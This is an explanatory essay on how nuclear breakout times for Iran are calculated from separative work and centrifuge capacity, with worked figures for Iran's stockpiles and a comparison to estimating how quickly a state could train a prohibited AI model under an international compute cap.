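# Nuclear Breakout Estimates for Iran and What They Teach About Estimating AI Training Breakout

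## What a breakout estimate measures

A breakout estimate is a calculation of how long a state would need to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one nuclear bomb if it abandoned its commitments and used all its enrichment equipment to do so. The best-known estimates concern Iran. In 2015, Iran and six world powers concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), which limited Iranian enrichment in return for sanctions relief, and supporters and opponents argued about it largely in terms of breakout time. AI governance researchers have since adopted the idea. An international agreement might forbid training AI models above a certain size, but the chips already installed in data centres would remain, and a state could use them to train a forbidden model. The breakout estimate is then how soon it could do so. In both cases, the estimate is a quantity of work divided by a rate of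 work, and most of the difficulty lies in finding those two numbers.

### Uranium and its enrichment

Natural uranium is about 99.3 percent uranium-238 and 0.7 percent uranium-235, which are isotopes, or forms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons. A uranium-235 nucleus splits easily when a neutron strikes it, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split other nuclei in a chain reaction. Uranium-238 cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself because it captures too many neutrons without splitting. Most power reactors and all uranium bombs therefore need a higher share of uranium-235 than natural uranium contains, and enrichment is the process of raising that share.

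The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so enrichment has to exploit the very small difference in their mass. Holdren's *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* describes how a gas centrifuge does this. A rotor spins uranium hexafluoride, a gas, at 50,000 revolutions per minute or more. The slightly heavier molecules containing uranium-238 move towards the wall, which leaves the gas near the axis a little richer in uranium-235. One centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so operators pipe many of them together in a cascade, where each stage passes its richer stream forward to the next and its poorer stream back to the one before. The uranium that goes in is called the feed, the enriched part that comes out is the product, and the depleted remainder is the tails.

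A few concentrations recur in the Iranian case. The middle column below gives the number of uranium-238 atoms per uranium-235 atom, calculated from the percentages.

| Share of uranium-235 | Uranium-238 atoms per uranium-235 atom | Significance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 142 | Uranium as mined |
| 3 to 5% | 32 to 19 | Fuel for nearly all commercial reactors |
| 20% | 4 | Boundary between low and high enriched uranium |
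| 60% | 0.7 | Highest level Iran produced before the strikes of June 2025 |
| 90% and above | 0.1 | Weapon-grade |

The range for reactor fuel comes from the U.S. Department of Energy's *Uranium Enrichment, Explained* (2025). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses the 20 percent boundary in its safeguards glossary. According to Holdren, a uranium explosive becomes possible in theory at roughly that level, though the mass required would be impractically large. Designers prefer more than 90 percent because it reduces the mass needed. But 60 percent is already weapon-usable. Holdren cites unclassified calculations in which a fairly simple bomb designed for 93 percent uranium still gives about a quarter of the yield when loaded with the same mass of 60 percent material.

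Most of the work of enriching uranium to 90 percent is done at low concentrations, so uranium at 60 percent is much more than two thirds of the way there. Enriching natural uranium to 5 percent means removing about 123 of the 142 unwanted atoms that accompany each useful one, whereas going from 60 to 90 percent means removing fewer than six for every ten useful ones. Engineers measure this work in separative work units (SWU), which depend only on the amounts and concentrations of feed, product and tails, and they rate a centrifuge by how many SWU it delivers in a year.

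### One bomb's worth

The end point of the calculation comes from the rules the IAEA uses to plan inspections. Its glossary defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". For high enriched uranium this is 25 kg of uranium-235, the amount contained in 27 or 28 kg of weapon-grade uranium. Public discussion does not always distinguish the two weights. FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015), a critique from an American think tank, describes the official calculation as one for around 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium. The difference is about a tenth, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

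A more serious question is how well 25 kg represents a bomb. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, objects to the common description of this figure as the minimum needed for a weapon. The IAEA uses it to set how often inspectors must visit, so that nobody can divert that much between visits. The IAEA's figure for plutonium is 8 kg and the US Department of Energy's is 4 kg. Moore estimates that adopting the lower figure would require the agency to inspect about twice as often, which it does not have the money to do. In the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, analysts from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, restate an earlier and stronger criticism that the IAEA's values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are not technically defensible and should be reduced by a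 factor of about eight.

If a bomb can be made with less than 25 kg of uranium-235 (one "significant quantity"), an estimate that assumes 25 kg overstates breakout time by at least the ratio of 25 kg to the amount needed. The larger figure can still be reasonably defended for Iran. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) notes that experienced nuclear states have made warheads with less material, but that Iran has never built or tested a device and would probably need a full significant quantity or more to allow for waste in manufacture.

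### Breakout time

Breakout time is the time a state would need to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb. It covers only the period until the state has enough enriched gas. Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* stresses that the state would still have to turn the gas into metal, build the explosive device and fit it to a missile. Breakout time also doesn't measure intent, since every country has one, including countries with no interest in a bomb.

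The general form of the calculation is short:

**breakout time = work still to be done ÷ rate of work**

The work still to be done is the separative work needed for one bomb's worth of uranium, less the work already put into the enriched uranium the state holds. The rate is the number of centrifuges multiplied by the output of each. Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, calculated Iran's breakout time shortly before the 2015 agreement, in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*. Enriching natural uranium into a bomb's worth takes about 5,000 separative work units (SWU). Iran then had about 9,000 working first-generation IR-1 centrifuges, and at 1 SWU a year each they would need 5,000 ÷ 9,000 = 0.56 years, or between six and seven months. At 0.75 SWU a year, the low end of Heinonen's performance range, they would need nearly nine months. If Iran fed in its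 stock of 3.5 percent enriched uranium instead of natural uranium, he put the time at three months.

The estimate appealed to diplomats because it is given in months. A count of centrifuges means little to a legislator, but anyone can compare a number of months with the time that inspectors, governments and, in the last resort, air forces would need. The Arms Control Association says the estimate "establishes a time frame for intervention". Heinonen accordingly divided breakout time into the time to detect a violation and the time to act on it. If Iran did not hide the work, he expected the IAEA to notice within perhaps two weeks and its board to need one or two more before taking formal action. If Iran did try to hide it, detection would depend on environmental samples, which take at least two months to collect and analyse, and then on a second round of samples and Iranian explanations lasting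 another month. That would leave three or four months for a response.

American officials publicly used breakout time as a measure. In 2014 Secretary of State John Kerry told Congress that Iran could produce the material in about two months and that six to twelve months would be "significantly more", according to The Iran Primer's *Kerry*. By October of that year he wanted at least a year because it "gives us the opportunity to respond". Iran Watch's *What Does a One Year "Breakout" Really Mean?* quotes him along with an earlier interview in which Gary Samore, a former White House adviser on weapons of mass destruction, said that a year's notice would be more than enough time to destroy the facility. When the outline of the agreement came out in April 2015, Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz said that it would lengthen breakout from two or three months to at least a year, for at least ten years,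 according to JTA's *Moniz* (2015). Critics soon disputed the one-year estimate.

The limits act on both halves of the division. *Annex I*, the technical part of the agreement, published by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), limited Iran to 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges, in at most 30 cascades at its Natanz plant, for ten years. For fifteen years Iran could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and hold no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride at that level, and it had to stop enriching at Fordow, its second plant, which is underground. About a third of the weight of uranium hexafluoride is fluorine, so the stockpile limit allowed only some 203 kg of uranium, containing about 7.4 kg of uranium-235, less than a third of a significant quantity. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Iran gave up 98 percent of its uranium stockpile and removed more than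 13,000 centrifuges to comply. The United States withdrew from the agreement in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019.

### Training, chips and a cap

Most current AI models are neural networks, which use a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers set the weights through training, in which computers process enormous amounts of data and adjust the weights step by step. Developers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic, and the total for a training run is the model's training compute. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, reported that the training compute of notable models had doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. Runs on that scale need thousands of specialised AI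 chips linked in a data centre. Developers then run the finished model for users, which is called inference. A single use takes very little computing compared with training, but there are so many uses that by 2024 inference took up most of the world's AI computing.

Training compute is the nearest thing in AI to separative work, and governments have already written rules around it. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required American companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which no publicly known model had then reached, and computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but its two thresholds still illustrate the arithmetic of a breakout estimate. A cluster at the second threshold would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or under twelve days, if every chip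 worked at full speed throughout, which never happens in practice.

Unlike a reporting rule, which leaves developers free to train what they like, a cap would forbid any training run above a stated number of operations. An international cap would require states to enforce that limit on everyone within their borders, including themselves. No such agreement exists. Sastry and colleagues sketch some mechanisms that could support one, including an international registry of AI chips, physical limits on networking between chips so that nobody can connect enough of them for a very large run, and requirements that several parties consent to a risky run. They offer these as possibilities to examine and disagree among themselves about which, if any, would be desirable.

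A cap on AI training would probably leave most chips in place, because the chips that train models also run them. The JCPOA similarly let Iran keep 5,060 centrifuges running for civil purposes. Breakout time for AI is therefore the time needed to train a prohibited model on chips already held. It equals the number of operations needed to train the model, divided by the product of the number of chips, the speed of each chip, and the fraction of that speed achieved in a real training run.

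### The chip as a centrifuge

Sastry and colleagues set out the parallel between AI and uranium in an appendix. Miners and mills turn ore into yellowcake, a uranium concentrate, which is then enriched into low or high enriched uranium. In AI, factories turn raw materials into chips, and training on those chips produces a model below or above some level of capability. Both processes are slow, expensive and potentially open to monitoring. Read literally, this scheme puts chips in the place of uranium, which Sastry and colleagues correct in a footnote. Chips process data, so a chip in use is comparable to a centrifuge, and a data centre to an enrichment plant. A breakout calculation needs this corrected version, because the rate of work in both cases depends on the number of machines and the output of each.

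The paper calls the analogy imperfect. Highly enriched uranium has fairly few uses, while a capable model has a great many, so having one reveals less about its owner's purpose. Chips are not radioactive, so they are harder to find at a border, and inspectors cannot use the methods that match radiation to the properties of uranium or plutonium. The institutions that track nuclear material also took decades to build, often in reaction to crises, and are still a patchwork. The comparison favours controls on AI in one respect, because some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company, whereas each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

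The most damaging caveat from Sastry and colleagues is that trained models can be copied. If a model's weights become public, they write, a person with moderate expertise in machine learning can bypass the computing that training required, and running a model takes far less computing than training it. Information about bomb design also spreads easily, but it has seldom been enough to produce a weapon, because whoever holds it still lacks the material, whereas model weights are the finished product. Copying undermines the breakout calculation because a state that obtains the weights of a prohibited model has no training left to do, however few chips inspectors have counted. A second copy of a model costs almost nothing, while a state that wants a second bomb has to enrich more uranium, which inspectors can weigh.

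## How much enrichment work a bomb needs, and how much a stockpile already contains

Heinonen's figure of about 5,000 SWU for a bomb's worth of uranium comes from a standard enrichment industry formula. The same formula gives the work that remains when a state starts from uranium it has already enriched. For Iran in 2025, that was about one percent of the total.

### Mass balance and separative work

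An enrichment plant neither creates nor destroys uranium. Whatever goes in must come out, and this is true of uranium as a whole and of uranium-235 alone:

**F = P + W**

**F·xf = P·xp + W·xw**

F, P and W are the masses of feed, product and tails (W stands for waste), and xf, xp and xw are the shares of uranium-235 in each. A bomb-maker's needs fix P and xp, and the uranium to hand fixes xf. The tails concentration, xw, is a choice, because the operator decides how thoroughly to strip uranium-235 out of the feed before discarding it. Once the operator has chosen it, the two equations give the amount of feed:

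**F = P × (xp − xw) ÷ (xf − xw)**

According to MIT course notes, each kilogram of reactor fuel enriched to 3 percent, with 0.2 percent tails, takes 5.5 kg of natural uranium. A kilogram of weapon-grade uranium takes around 200 kg.

The separative work is then:

**SWU = P·V(xp) + W·V(xw) − F·V(xf)**

**V(x) = (2x − 1) · ln(x ÷ (1 − x))**

Here ln is the natural logarithm and V is called the value function. The formula adds the values of the two streams that leave and subtracts the value of the one that enters. V is a pure number, so separative work has units of mass, and one SWU is strictly one kilogram of separative work. The physicist Paul Dirac developed the idea in 1941, according to *Separation Theory*, a Federation of American Scientists primer by Barzashka and Oelrich.

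The name "value" is misleading, because V measures how well separated the isotopes are. It is highest for uranium that is almost pure in either isotope. V is 5.77 for tails at 0.3 percent uranium-235, 4.87 for natural uranium, 0.83 at 20 percent, zero for an even mixture and 1.76 at 90 percent. The formula has to subtract the value of the feed because natural uranium, which is nearly all uranium-238, is already well separated.

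The odd shape of V follows from one requirement, that a centrifuge should have the same rating whatever concentration it is working on. Glaser (2008), in *Characteristics of the Gas Centrifuge for Uranium Enrichment*, sets out the reasoning. A centrifuge splits its feed into two streams of slightly different concentration, and the difference is proportional to x(1 − x). That product is zero for a pure isotope, where there is nothing to separate, and largest for an even mixture. The value gained in one such split is approximately

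**½ · F · θ(1 − θ) · (xp − xw)² · V″(xf)**

where θ is the fraction of the feed that leaves as product and V″ is the second derivative of V. The squared difference varies with concentration as [x(1 − x)]². The gain can therefore be the same at every concentration only if V″ equals 1 ÷ [x(1 − x)]², and integrating that twice gives the formula for V. (The integration also produces a constant and a term proportional to x, but the mass balance cancels both.) As a result, a machine rated at 5 SWU a year can in principle deliver 5 SWU a year on natural uranium or on 60 percent uranium, and a breakout estimate can divide the work by a single rate.

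### One bomb from natural uranium

One bomb here means one significant quantity, 25 kg of uranium-235, or 25 ÷ 0.9 = 27.78 kg of uranium enriched to 90 percent. If the operator starts with natural uranium, which is 0.711 percent uranium-235, and sets the tails at 0.3 percent, the feed is 27.78 × (0.90 − 0.003) ÷ (0.00711 − 0.003) = 6,062 kg. The remaining 6,035 kg is tails.

| Stream | Mass of uranium | Share of uranium-235 | V | Mass × V |
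|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 27.78 kg | 90% | 1.758 | 49 |
| Tails | 6,035 kg | 0.3% | 5.771 | 34,828 |
| Feed | 6,062 kg | 0.711% | 4.869 | 29,517 |

The work is 49 + 34,828 − 29,517 = 5,360 SWU, the figure Barzashka and Oelrich also give, or 193 SWU per kilogram of product. The product contributes only 49 SWU. In the formula, nearly all the work comes from reducing six tonnes of uranium from 0.711 to 0.3 percent. Because the answer is a small difference between two large numbers, anyone repeating the calculation should keep at least three decimals in V. Rounding 4.869 to 4.9 changes the result by almost 190 SWU.

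Six tonnes of natural uranium contains 43 kg of uranium-235. Enrichment puts 25 kg of it in the product and leaves 18 kg, or 42 percent, in the tails.

Barzashka and Oelrich also compare this with the work of enriching fuel for a power reactor. A large 1,000-megawatt reactor needs about 27.5 tonnes of uranium enriched to 3.3 percent each year, which takes 109,000 SWU to produce. A plant just big enough to supply that reactor could instead make the uranium for 20 bombs a year. So even an enrichment programme that is small by commercial standards can worry other governments.

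### Starting from uranium already enriched

A state with a stock of enriched uranium can feed that into its centrifuges instead, and the same formula applies. The table repeats the calculation for one bomb from four kinds of feed. In each of the lower rows, the tails have the same concentration as the feed in the row above, since a plant can send them back to the point where uranium of that concentration normally enters. The last column is the work already done to make the feed from natural uranium, with 0.3 percent tails.

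| Feed | Tails | Feed for one bomb | Work left to do | Work already in the feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.711% (natural) | 0.3% | 6,062 kg | 5,360 SWU | none |
| 3.5% | 0.711% | 889 kg | 1,500 SWU | 3,860 SWU |
| 20% | 3.5% | 146 kg | 291 SWU | 5,580 SWU |
| 60% | 20% | 49 kg | 62 SWU | 6,100 SWU |

Reactor fuel enriched to 3.5 percent already contains 72 percent of the enrichment work a bomb needs. About 5 percent of the work remains once uranium is enriched to 20 percent, and a little over 1 percent remains at 60 percent.

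For the 3.5 percent feed, the last two columns add up to 5,360 SWU, as they should. For the 20 and 60 percent feeds they add up to more, because the tails still contain some of the earlier work. Making a bomb from 49 kg of 60 percent uranium leaves 21 kg of tails at 20 percent. Those tails took about 800 SWU to produce, and the state can use them again. The 62 SWU is therefore the right figure for how soon the first bomb's worth could be ready, but it slightly overstates how advanced a stockpile is if the aim is to use every kilogram.

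Most of the work comes early because that is when the plant handles the most uranium. A centrifuge multiplies the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by a roughly constant factor. Each of the four steps, from natural uranium to 3.5, 20, 60 and 90 percent, multiplies that ratio by between five and seven, so each needs a similar number of stages in series. But the first step handles six tonnes of uranium and the last handles 49 kg, so the last step needs correspondingly fewer centrifuges in parallel at each stage.

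Glaser gives the example of a Pakistani design, apparently proposed for Libya's secret weapons programme, with 5,832 centrifuges in four groups.

| Step | Centrifuges | Share of the work | Uranium entering, per kg of final product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural to 3.5% | 3,936 | 68.2% | 311 kg |
| 3.5% to 20% | 1,312 | 22.6% | 32 kg |
| 20% to 60% | 456 | 6.8% | 4.6 kg |
| 60% to 90% | 128 | 2.4% | 1.5 kg |

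The last group, which enriched uranium from 60 percent to weapon-grade, had fewer machines than the 164 in one of Iran's standard early cascades. It did 2.4 percent of the work, about twice the share implied by the table of feeds, because the Libyan design stripped the tails of every group back to natural uranium instead of stopping at 20 percent. Lincy and Milhollin (2025), in *Iran's Nuclear Timetable*, give a looser figure of "over 90%" for the work done by 60 percent, which also leaves very little to do.

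This is also why arms-control analysts worry about stocks of low-enriched uranium. Glaser concludes that stocks of enriched hexafluoride in civilian programmes should be kept as small as possible, because most of the separative work needed for a bomb has already gone into that material.

### What the choice of tails does

The results so far depend on the tails the operator chooses. Lower tails extract more of the uranium-235, so a bomb needs less feed but more enrichment work, because the last of the uranium-235 is the hardest to extract. The following figures are again for one bomb.

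| Feed | Tails | Feed for one bomb | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 0.2% | 4,880 kg | 6,320 SWU |
| Natural | 0.3% | 6,060 kg | 5,360 SWU |
| Natural | 0.4% | 8,000 kg | 4,730 SWU |
| 3.5% | 0.3% | 779 kg | 1,980 SWU |
| 3.5% | 0.711% | 889 kg | 1,500 SWU |
| 3.5% | 2.0% | 1,630 kg | 1,010 SWU |

Heinonen's round figure of 5,000 SWU corresponds to tails between 0.3 and 0.4 percent. The choice of tails matters more with enriched feed, where moving from 0.3 to 2 percent halves the enrichment work and doubles the feed needed. Compared with starting from natural uranium at 0.3 percent tails, enriched feed saves 63 percent of the work at 0.3 percent tails and 81 percent at 2 percent. The Federation of American Scientists' *Centrifuges and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation* puts the saving in time at more than 65 percent, which falls within that range.

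An operator in a hurry may be unable to choose the tails, because the plant's piping largely determines them. Glaser simulated the simplest method, batch recycling, in which operators pass the uranium through the unmodified cascades again. A cascade built to enrich natural uranium to 3.5 percent takes 3.5 percent uranium to about 16 percent, with 2 percent tails. A second pass at a lower flow rate takes this to 91 percent, with 7.6 percent tails. The operators set aside the tails from both passes. Each kilogram of weapon-grade uranium takes 90 kg of the 3.5 percent material and 45 SWU, compared with 32 kg and 54 SWU if the cascades are connected to each other, as in the Libyan design. One bomb therefore takes 2,500 kg and 1,250 SWU by batch recycling, or about 890 kg and 1,490 SWU with connected cascades. Batch recycling needs less separative work and no new pipes, but nearly three times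 as much enriched uranium.

Starting from natural uranium, batch recycling takes 387 SWU per kilogram of product in Glaser's simulation, compared with 165 for connected cascades, because its later passes discard uranium that the machines have already enriched. The SWU formula gives the minimum work required for a given set of feed, product and tails, and a real plant can need much more if it mixes or discards uranium it has already enriched.

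The amount of low-enriched uranium considered enough for a bomb also depends on these assumptions. The IAEA's value for uranium enriched below 20 percent, as reproduced by Moore, is 75 kg of uranium-235, three times its value for high-enriched uranium. At 3.5 percent enrichment, that is about 2,140 kg of uranium, which is close to the 2,500 kg that Glaser's batch recycling would use and more than twice the 889 kg that would be enough in a well-connected plant.

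### Running out of feed, or running out of work

If a state has plenty of enriched uranium, its breakout time depends on how many SWU its centrifuges deliver. More feed helps only by letting it leave more U-235 in the tails, which reduces the SWU it needs. A state with too little enriched uranium uses up its stock and has to make the rest of the bomb material from natural uranium at 193 SWU per kilogram, so it loses most of the advantage of having a stock.

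The JCPOA was designed to put Iran in the second position. Its stockpile cap amounted to 203 kg of uranium enriched to 3.67 percent. With 0.3 percent tails, this would yield 7.6 kg of weapon-grade uranium for about 530 SWU. Enriching natural uranium to make the other 20.2 kg needed for a bomb would take 3,890 SWU. The total of around 4,420 SWU is only 18 percent less than a state with no enriched uranium would need.

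Heinonen's estimates for the Washington Institute before the agreement show a similar effect. He expected 6,500 IR-1 centrifuges to need about nine months with natural uranium, or seven to eight months if Iran also kept 500 kg of 3.5 percent hexafluoride. Iran actually held 7.5 to 8 tonnes at the time, which contained over 5,000 kg of uranium. That was enough for two bombs by batch recycling, or for five or six in connected cascades, so uranium supply would not have limited a first bomb.

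The best tails level also depends on whether feed or enrichment work is scarce. Barzashka and Oelrich consider a hypothetical plant with a capacity of 109,000 SWU a year, enough to serve one reactor, that is fed with reactor fuel enriched to 3.3 percent. It could make enough material for 52 bombs a year with tails of 0.3 percent, or 85 with tails of 1.2 percent. They assume that the supply of fuel is not the limit, which is a large assumption because the 85 bombs would use about 100 tonnes of it. If the state had only the 27.5 tonnes that the plant makes in a normal year, the lower tails would yield more bombs, 33 compared with 23.

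### Which kilograms

Published estimates also use different endpoints, sometimes within a single document. *Uranium*, a chapter on the JCPOA from Harvard's Belfer Center, defines breakout by 25 kg of uranium-235 in its text but by 25 kg of 90 percent enriched uranium in a note to its table of limits. Starting from natural uranium with 0.3 percent tails, the first definition requires 5,360 SWU and the second requires 4,820.

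Lincy and Milhollin, of the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, deliberately use a smaller endpoint. They start from a bomb design that circulated on the nuclear black market and that Iran had access to. Its core contains 16 kg of highly enriched uranium metal. They assume that about 20 percent of the uranium is lost in turning gas into finished metal, so each weapon requires 20 kg of uranium enriched to 90 percent. Producing that much from natural uranium takes about 4,000 SWU, a quarter less than a significant quantity takes.

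The mass may also refer to either the uranium or the gas. Uranium makes up 67.6 percent of the weight of uranium hexafluoride, so one bomb's worth weighs about 40 kg as gas, according to the Belfer Center chapter. The separative work formula takes the mass of uranium, so using the weight of the gas overstates the work, or the number of bombs, by almost half. The JCPOA limited Iran's stockpile by the weight of hexafluoride, while the IAEA's recent reports give kilograms of uranium "in the form of UF6", meaning the weight of the uranium alone.

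A mix-up of this kind may explain an oddity in Lincy and Milhollin's timetable. They calculate that one weapon needs 33.6 kg of Iran's 60 percent uranium, and they cite the IAEA's figure of 408.6 kg for the stock in May 2025. That is enough for twelve weapons on their own assumptions, but they say it would fuel up to eight. If the 408.6 kg were the weight of the gas, it would contain 276 kg of uranium, enough for eight. They may instead have meant to be cautious.

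### Ten bombs or nine

The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) puts Iran's stock on 13 June 2025, the day the Israeli strikes began, at 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 percent. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg, and the agency estimated the rest from Iranian declarations and the past operation of the plants. The agency was still using the figure in November 2026, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, but could no longer confirm where the material was.

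News reports usually say that this 440.9 kg stock is enough for ten bombs. The Korea Times' *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*, for instance, gives ten "according to an IAEA yardstick". The yardstick is based only on how much uranium-235 the stock contains. At 60 percent, the 25 kg of uranium-235 counted as one bomb is contained in 41.7 kg of uranium, so the stock is enough for 10.6 bombs. But enrichment always leaves some uranium-235 in the tails. With tails of 20 percent, one bomb takes 48.6 kg, and the stock is enough for 9.1.

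| Tails | 60% uranium per bomb | Bombs from 440.9 kg | Work per bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 41.9 kg | 10 | 109 SWU |
| 8.9% | 44.1 kg | 10 | 76 SWU |
| 20% | 48.6 kg | 9 | 62 SWU |
| 40% | 69.4 kg | 6 | 47 SWU |

The stockpile is enough for ten bombs if the tails are below about 9 percent. Making all ten would take about 760 SWU, compared with 560 for nine at 20 percent tails. The tenth could also be made later, because the first nine would leave some 190 kg of uranium at 20 percent, enough for one more with a further 291 SWU. Tails of about 40 percent waste a lot of uranium, so they would suit a government that wanted a single bomb quickly but not one that wanted an arsenal.

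Small changes in the inputs can lower the count further. On the verified 432.9 kg alone, the stock at 20 percent tails falls just short of nine bombs. Because "up to 60 percent" is a ceiling, Lincy and Milhollin calculate with 54 percent. At that enrichment, the stock contains enough uranium-235 for nine bombs instead of ten, and it yields seven with 20 percent tails. Lincy and Milhollin's own assumptions of 20 kg per weapon and 1 percent tails would raise the count to thirteen, even at 54 percent. They add that Iran had enough 60 percent uranium to skip the final enrichment and build at least one gun-type device, a heavier design of the kind dropped on Hiroshima.

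Iran also held a much larger weight of uranium at lower concentrations. The next table uses the upper limit of each IAEA category, with tails of 20 percent for the 60 percent material, 3.5 percent for the 20 percent material and 0.711 percent for the rest.

| Stock on 13 June 2025 | Mass of uranium | Bombs | Work per bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 60% | 440.9 kg | 9 | 62 SWU |
| Up to 20% | 184.1 kg | 1 | 291 SWU |
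| Up to 5% | 6,024.4 kg | 10 | 1,200 SWU |
| Up to 2% | 2,391.1 kg | 1 | 2,090 SWU |

The whole stock could have yielded about 21 bombs with about 15,000 SWU of further enrichment, but the first nine would have taken less than 4 percent of that work. Uranium enriched to 60 percent made up only a twentieth of the stock by weight. Without it, a first bomb would have taken almost five times as much work, and without the 20 percent uranium as well, about nineteen times as much.

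## Centrifuge capacity: how many machines, how productive, how soon

The other half of a breakout estimate is the rate at which a state's centrifuges can do the remaining work:

**rate of work = number of machines × SWU per machine per year × share of machines running**

Outside analysts have had to estimate all three factors for Iran. They also have to add the time Iran would need to prepare its machines for the new task, so breakout time is the set-up time plus the work divided by the rate.

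### Installed, running and stored machines

A centrifuge may be enriching uranium, idle in a plant or in storage. Iran Watch's *Iran's Centrifuges* (2025) gives the number of centrifuges in Iran's three declared plants at the end of May 2025, two weeks before the Israeli strikes began.

| Model | Installed | Enriching | Idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| IR-1 | 7,260 | 7,260 | 0 |
| IR-2m | 7,060 | 5,666 | 1,394 |
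| IR-4 | 4,321 | 2,489 | 1,832 |
| IR-6 | 3,256 | 2,552 | 704 |
| Total | 21,897 | 17,967 | 3,930 |

The other three models are more powerful successors of the IR-1. Some of these figures are estimates, because the IAEA reports the number of cascades and Iran Watch multiplies it by an average of about 170 machines per cascade. Nobody outside Iran knows how many machines are in storage, because Iran has not let inspectors monitor centrifuge production since early 2021.

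The share of installed machines that are running has varied widely. The Wisconsin Project, which runs Iran Watch, tabulated inspectors' counts at the Natanz plant from 2007 to 2015. In November 2009 Iran was feeding uranium into 3,936 IR-1s while another 4,920 were idle. By May 2012 it was feeding 95 percent of those installed, but over the following year it installed machines faster than it started them, and the share fell to about 60 percent.

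An estimate that counts only running centrifuges assumes that Iran would leave the others off during a dash for a bomb, which is hard to believe. According to Heinonen's fact sheet for the Washington Institute, Iran had 9,000 idle IR-1s in 2015 in addition to the 9,000 in his main estimate, and starting them would have roughly halved the breakout time from natural uranium, to about three months. He also thought that Iran's 1,000 idle IR-2m machines would shorten the time by a further third, though his own output figures give a cut of only 22 to 27 percent.

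Adding up all of a state's enrichment capacity can also mislead. The Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), an American research group that has published many breakout estimates, put Iran's total capacity at 7,693 SWU a year in its *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2020), but warned against using this maximum to estimate breakout. ISIS usually leaves out the pilot plant at Natanz, where Iran tests new centrifuge models, because it thinks those machines would complicate a breakout without speeding it up.

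The JCPOA put most of Iran's centrifuges into storage, so how quickly Iran could reinstall them became an important assumption in breakout estimates. Negotiators had considered disabling the equipment, but the Foreign Policy Research Institute (2015) reports that analysts at the Institute for Science and International Security could not find even a hypothetical method that would take more than six months to reverse. Such measures had been tried only in North Korea, which undid many of them faster than expected.

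In Albright and Burkhard (2020), in *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks*, ISIS assumes that Iran could reinstall two cascades of IR-1s a month. Capacity then grows during the breakout. If R is the initial rate of work per month and g is the amount by which it rises each month, the work done after t months is

**R·t + ½·g·t²**

Under the JCPOA, Iran had 5,060 working IR-1s and needed about 4,420 SWU for a bomb, allowing for its small stock of enriched uranium. At 0.9 SWU a year per machine, R is 380 SWU a month. Reinstalling two cascades a month, or about 340 machines, would raise that capacity by about 25 SWU a month each month, so g is about 25. Enriching enough uranium for a bomb would take 11.6 months without reinstalled machines and nine months with them. Some ISIS estimates also included 1,000 stored IR-2m machines, which official estimates left out.

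### The IR-1

Analysts know the IR-1 best, because Iran has run thousands of them for years while inspectors recorded the uranium produced. The enrichment formula gives the output per machine. In the Wisconsin Project's assessment from late 2015, about 9,000 IR-1s at Natanz had been making 7.9 kg of 3.5 percent uranium hexafluoride a day, which contains 1,960 kg of uranium over a year. If the tails were at 0.4 percent, each kilogram of uranium took 3.64 SWU, so the plant did about 7,130 SWU a year, or 0.79 per machine, the figure the Wisconsin Project uses. At 0.3 percent, each kilogram took 4.34 SWU and the output was 0.94 per machine. Uncertainty about the tails therefore covers most of the range from 0.8 to 1 SWU that analysts usually quote.

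This method measures the output Iran got from its machines, which may be less than they can produce. The Wisconsin Project notes that inspectors count machines only when they visit, and that Iran can choose to run the plant more slowly. When production at Natanz later fell to 5.9 kg a day, the same calculation would have given 0.59 SWU per machine, although the centrifuges may have been as good as before.

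A direct test avoids some of these problems. According to the Arms Control Association, the *New York Times* reported in 2015 that the United States had its own cascade of IR-1s, which it used to check its assumptions about their performance. The results are not public. Heinonen and Henderson (2015), in *How to Make Sure Iran's One-Year Nuclear Breakout Time Does Not Shrink*, cite ISIS analysts as saying that Washington used a figure of 0.9 to 1.0 SWU a year per machine, while Tehran used 0.66.

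Early estimates were much higher. Arms Control Wonk's *Estimating SWU with Expert Opinion* (2009) collected ten expert estimates published between 2005 and 2009, which ranged from 0.5 to 2.2 SWU a year. Those of 2 or more described the design's theoretical output. The rest averaged a little under 1 and had been falling as data from Natanz came in. Two months later, Arms Control Wonk's *Consensus Emerges on Iran's Centrifuges* (2010) reported that ISIS had lowered its estimate from 1.0–1.5 to 0.5–1.0, in line with other analysts' estimates. These analysts drew mostly on the same IAEA reports, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent estimates would be, but years of further production did not overturn their conclusion.

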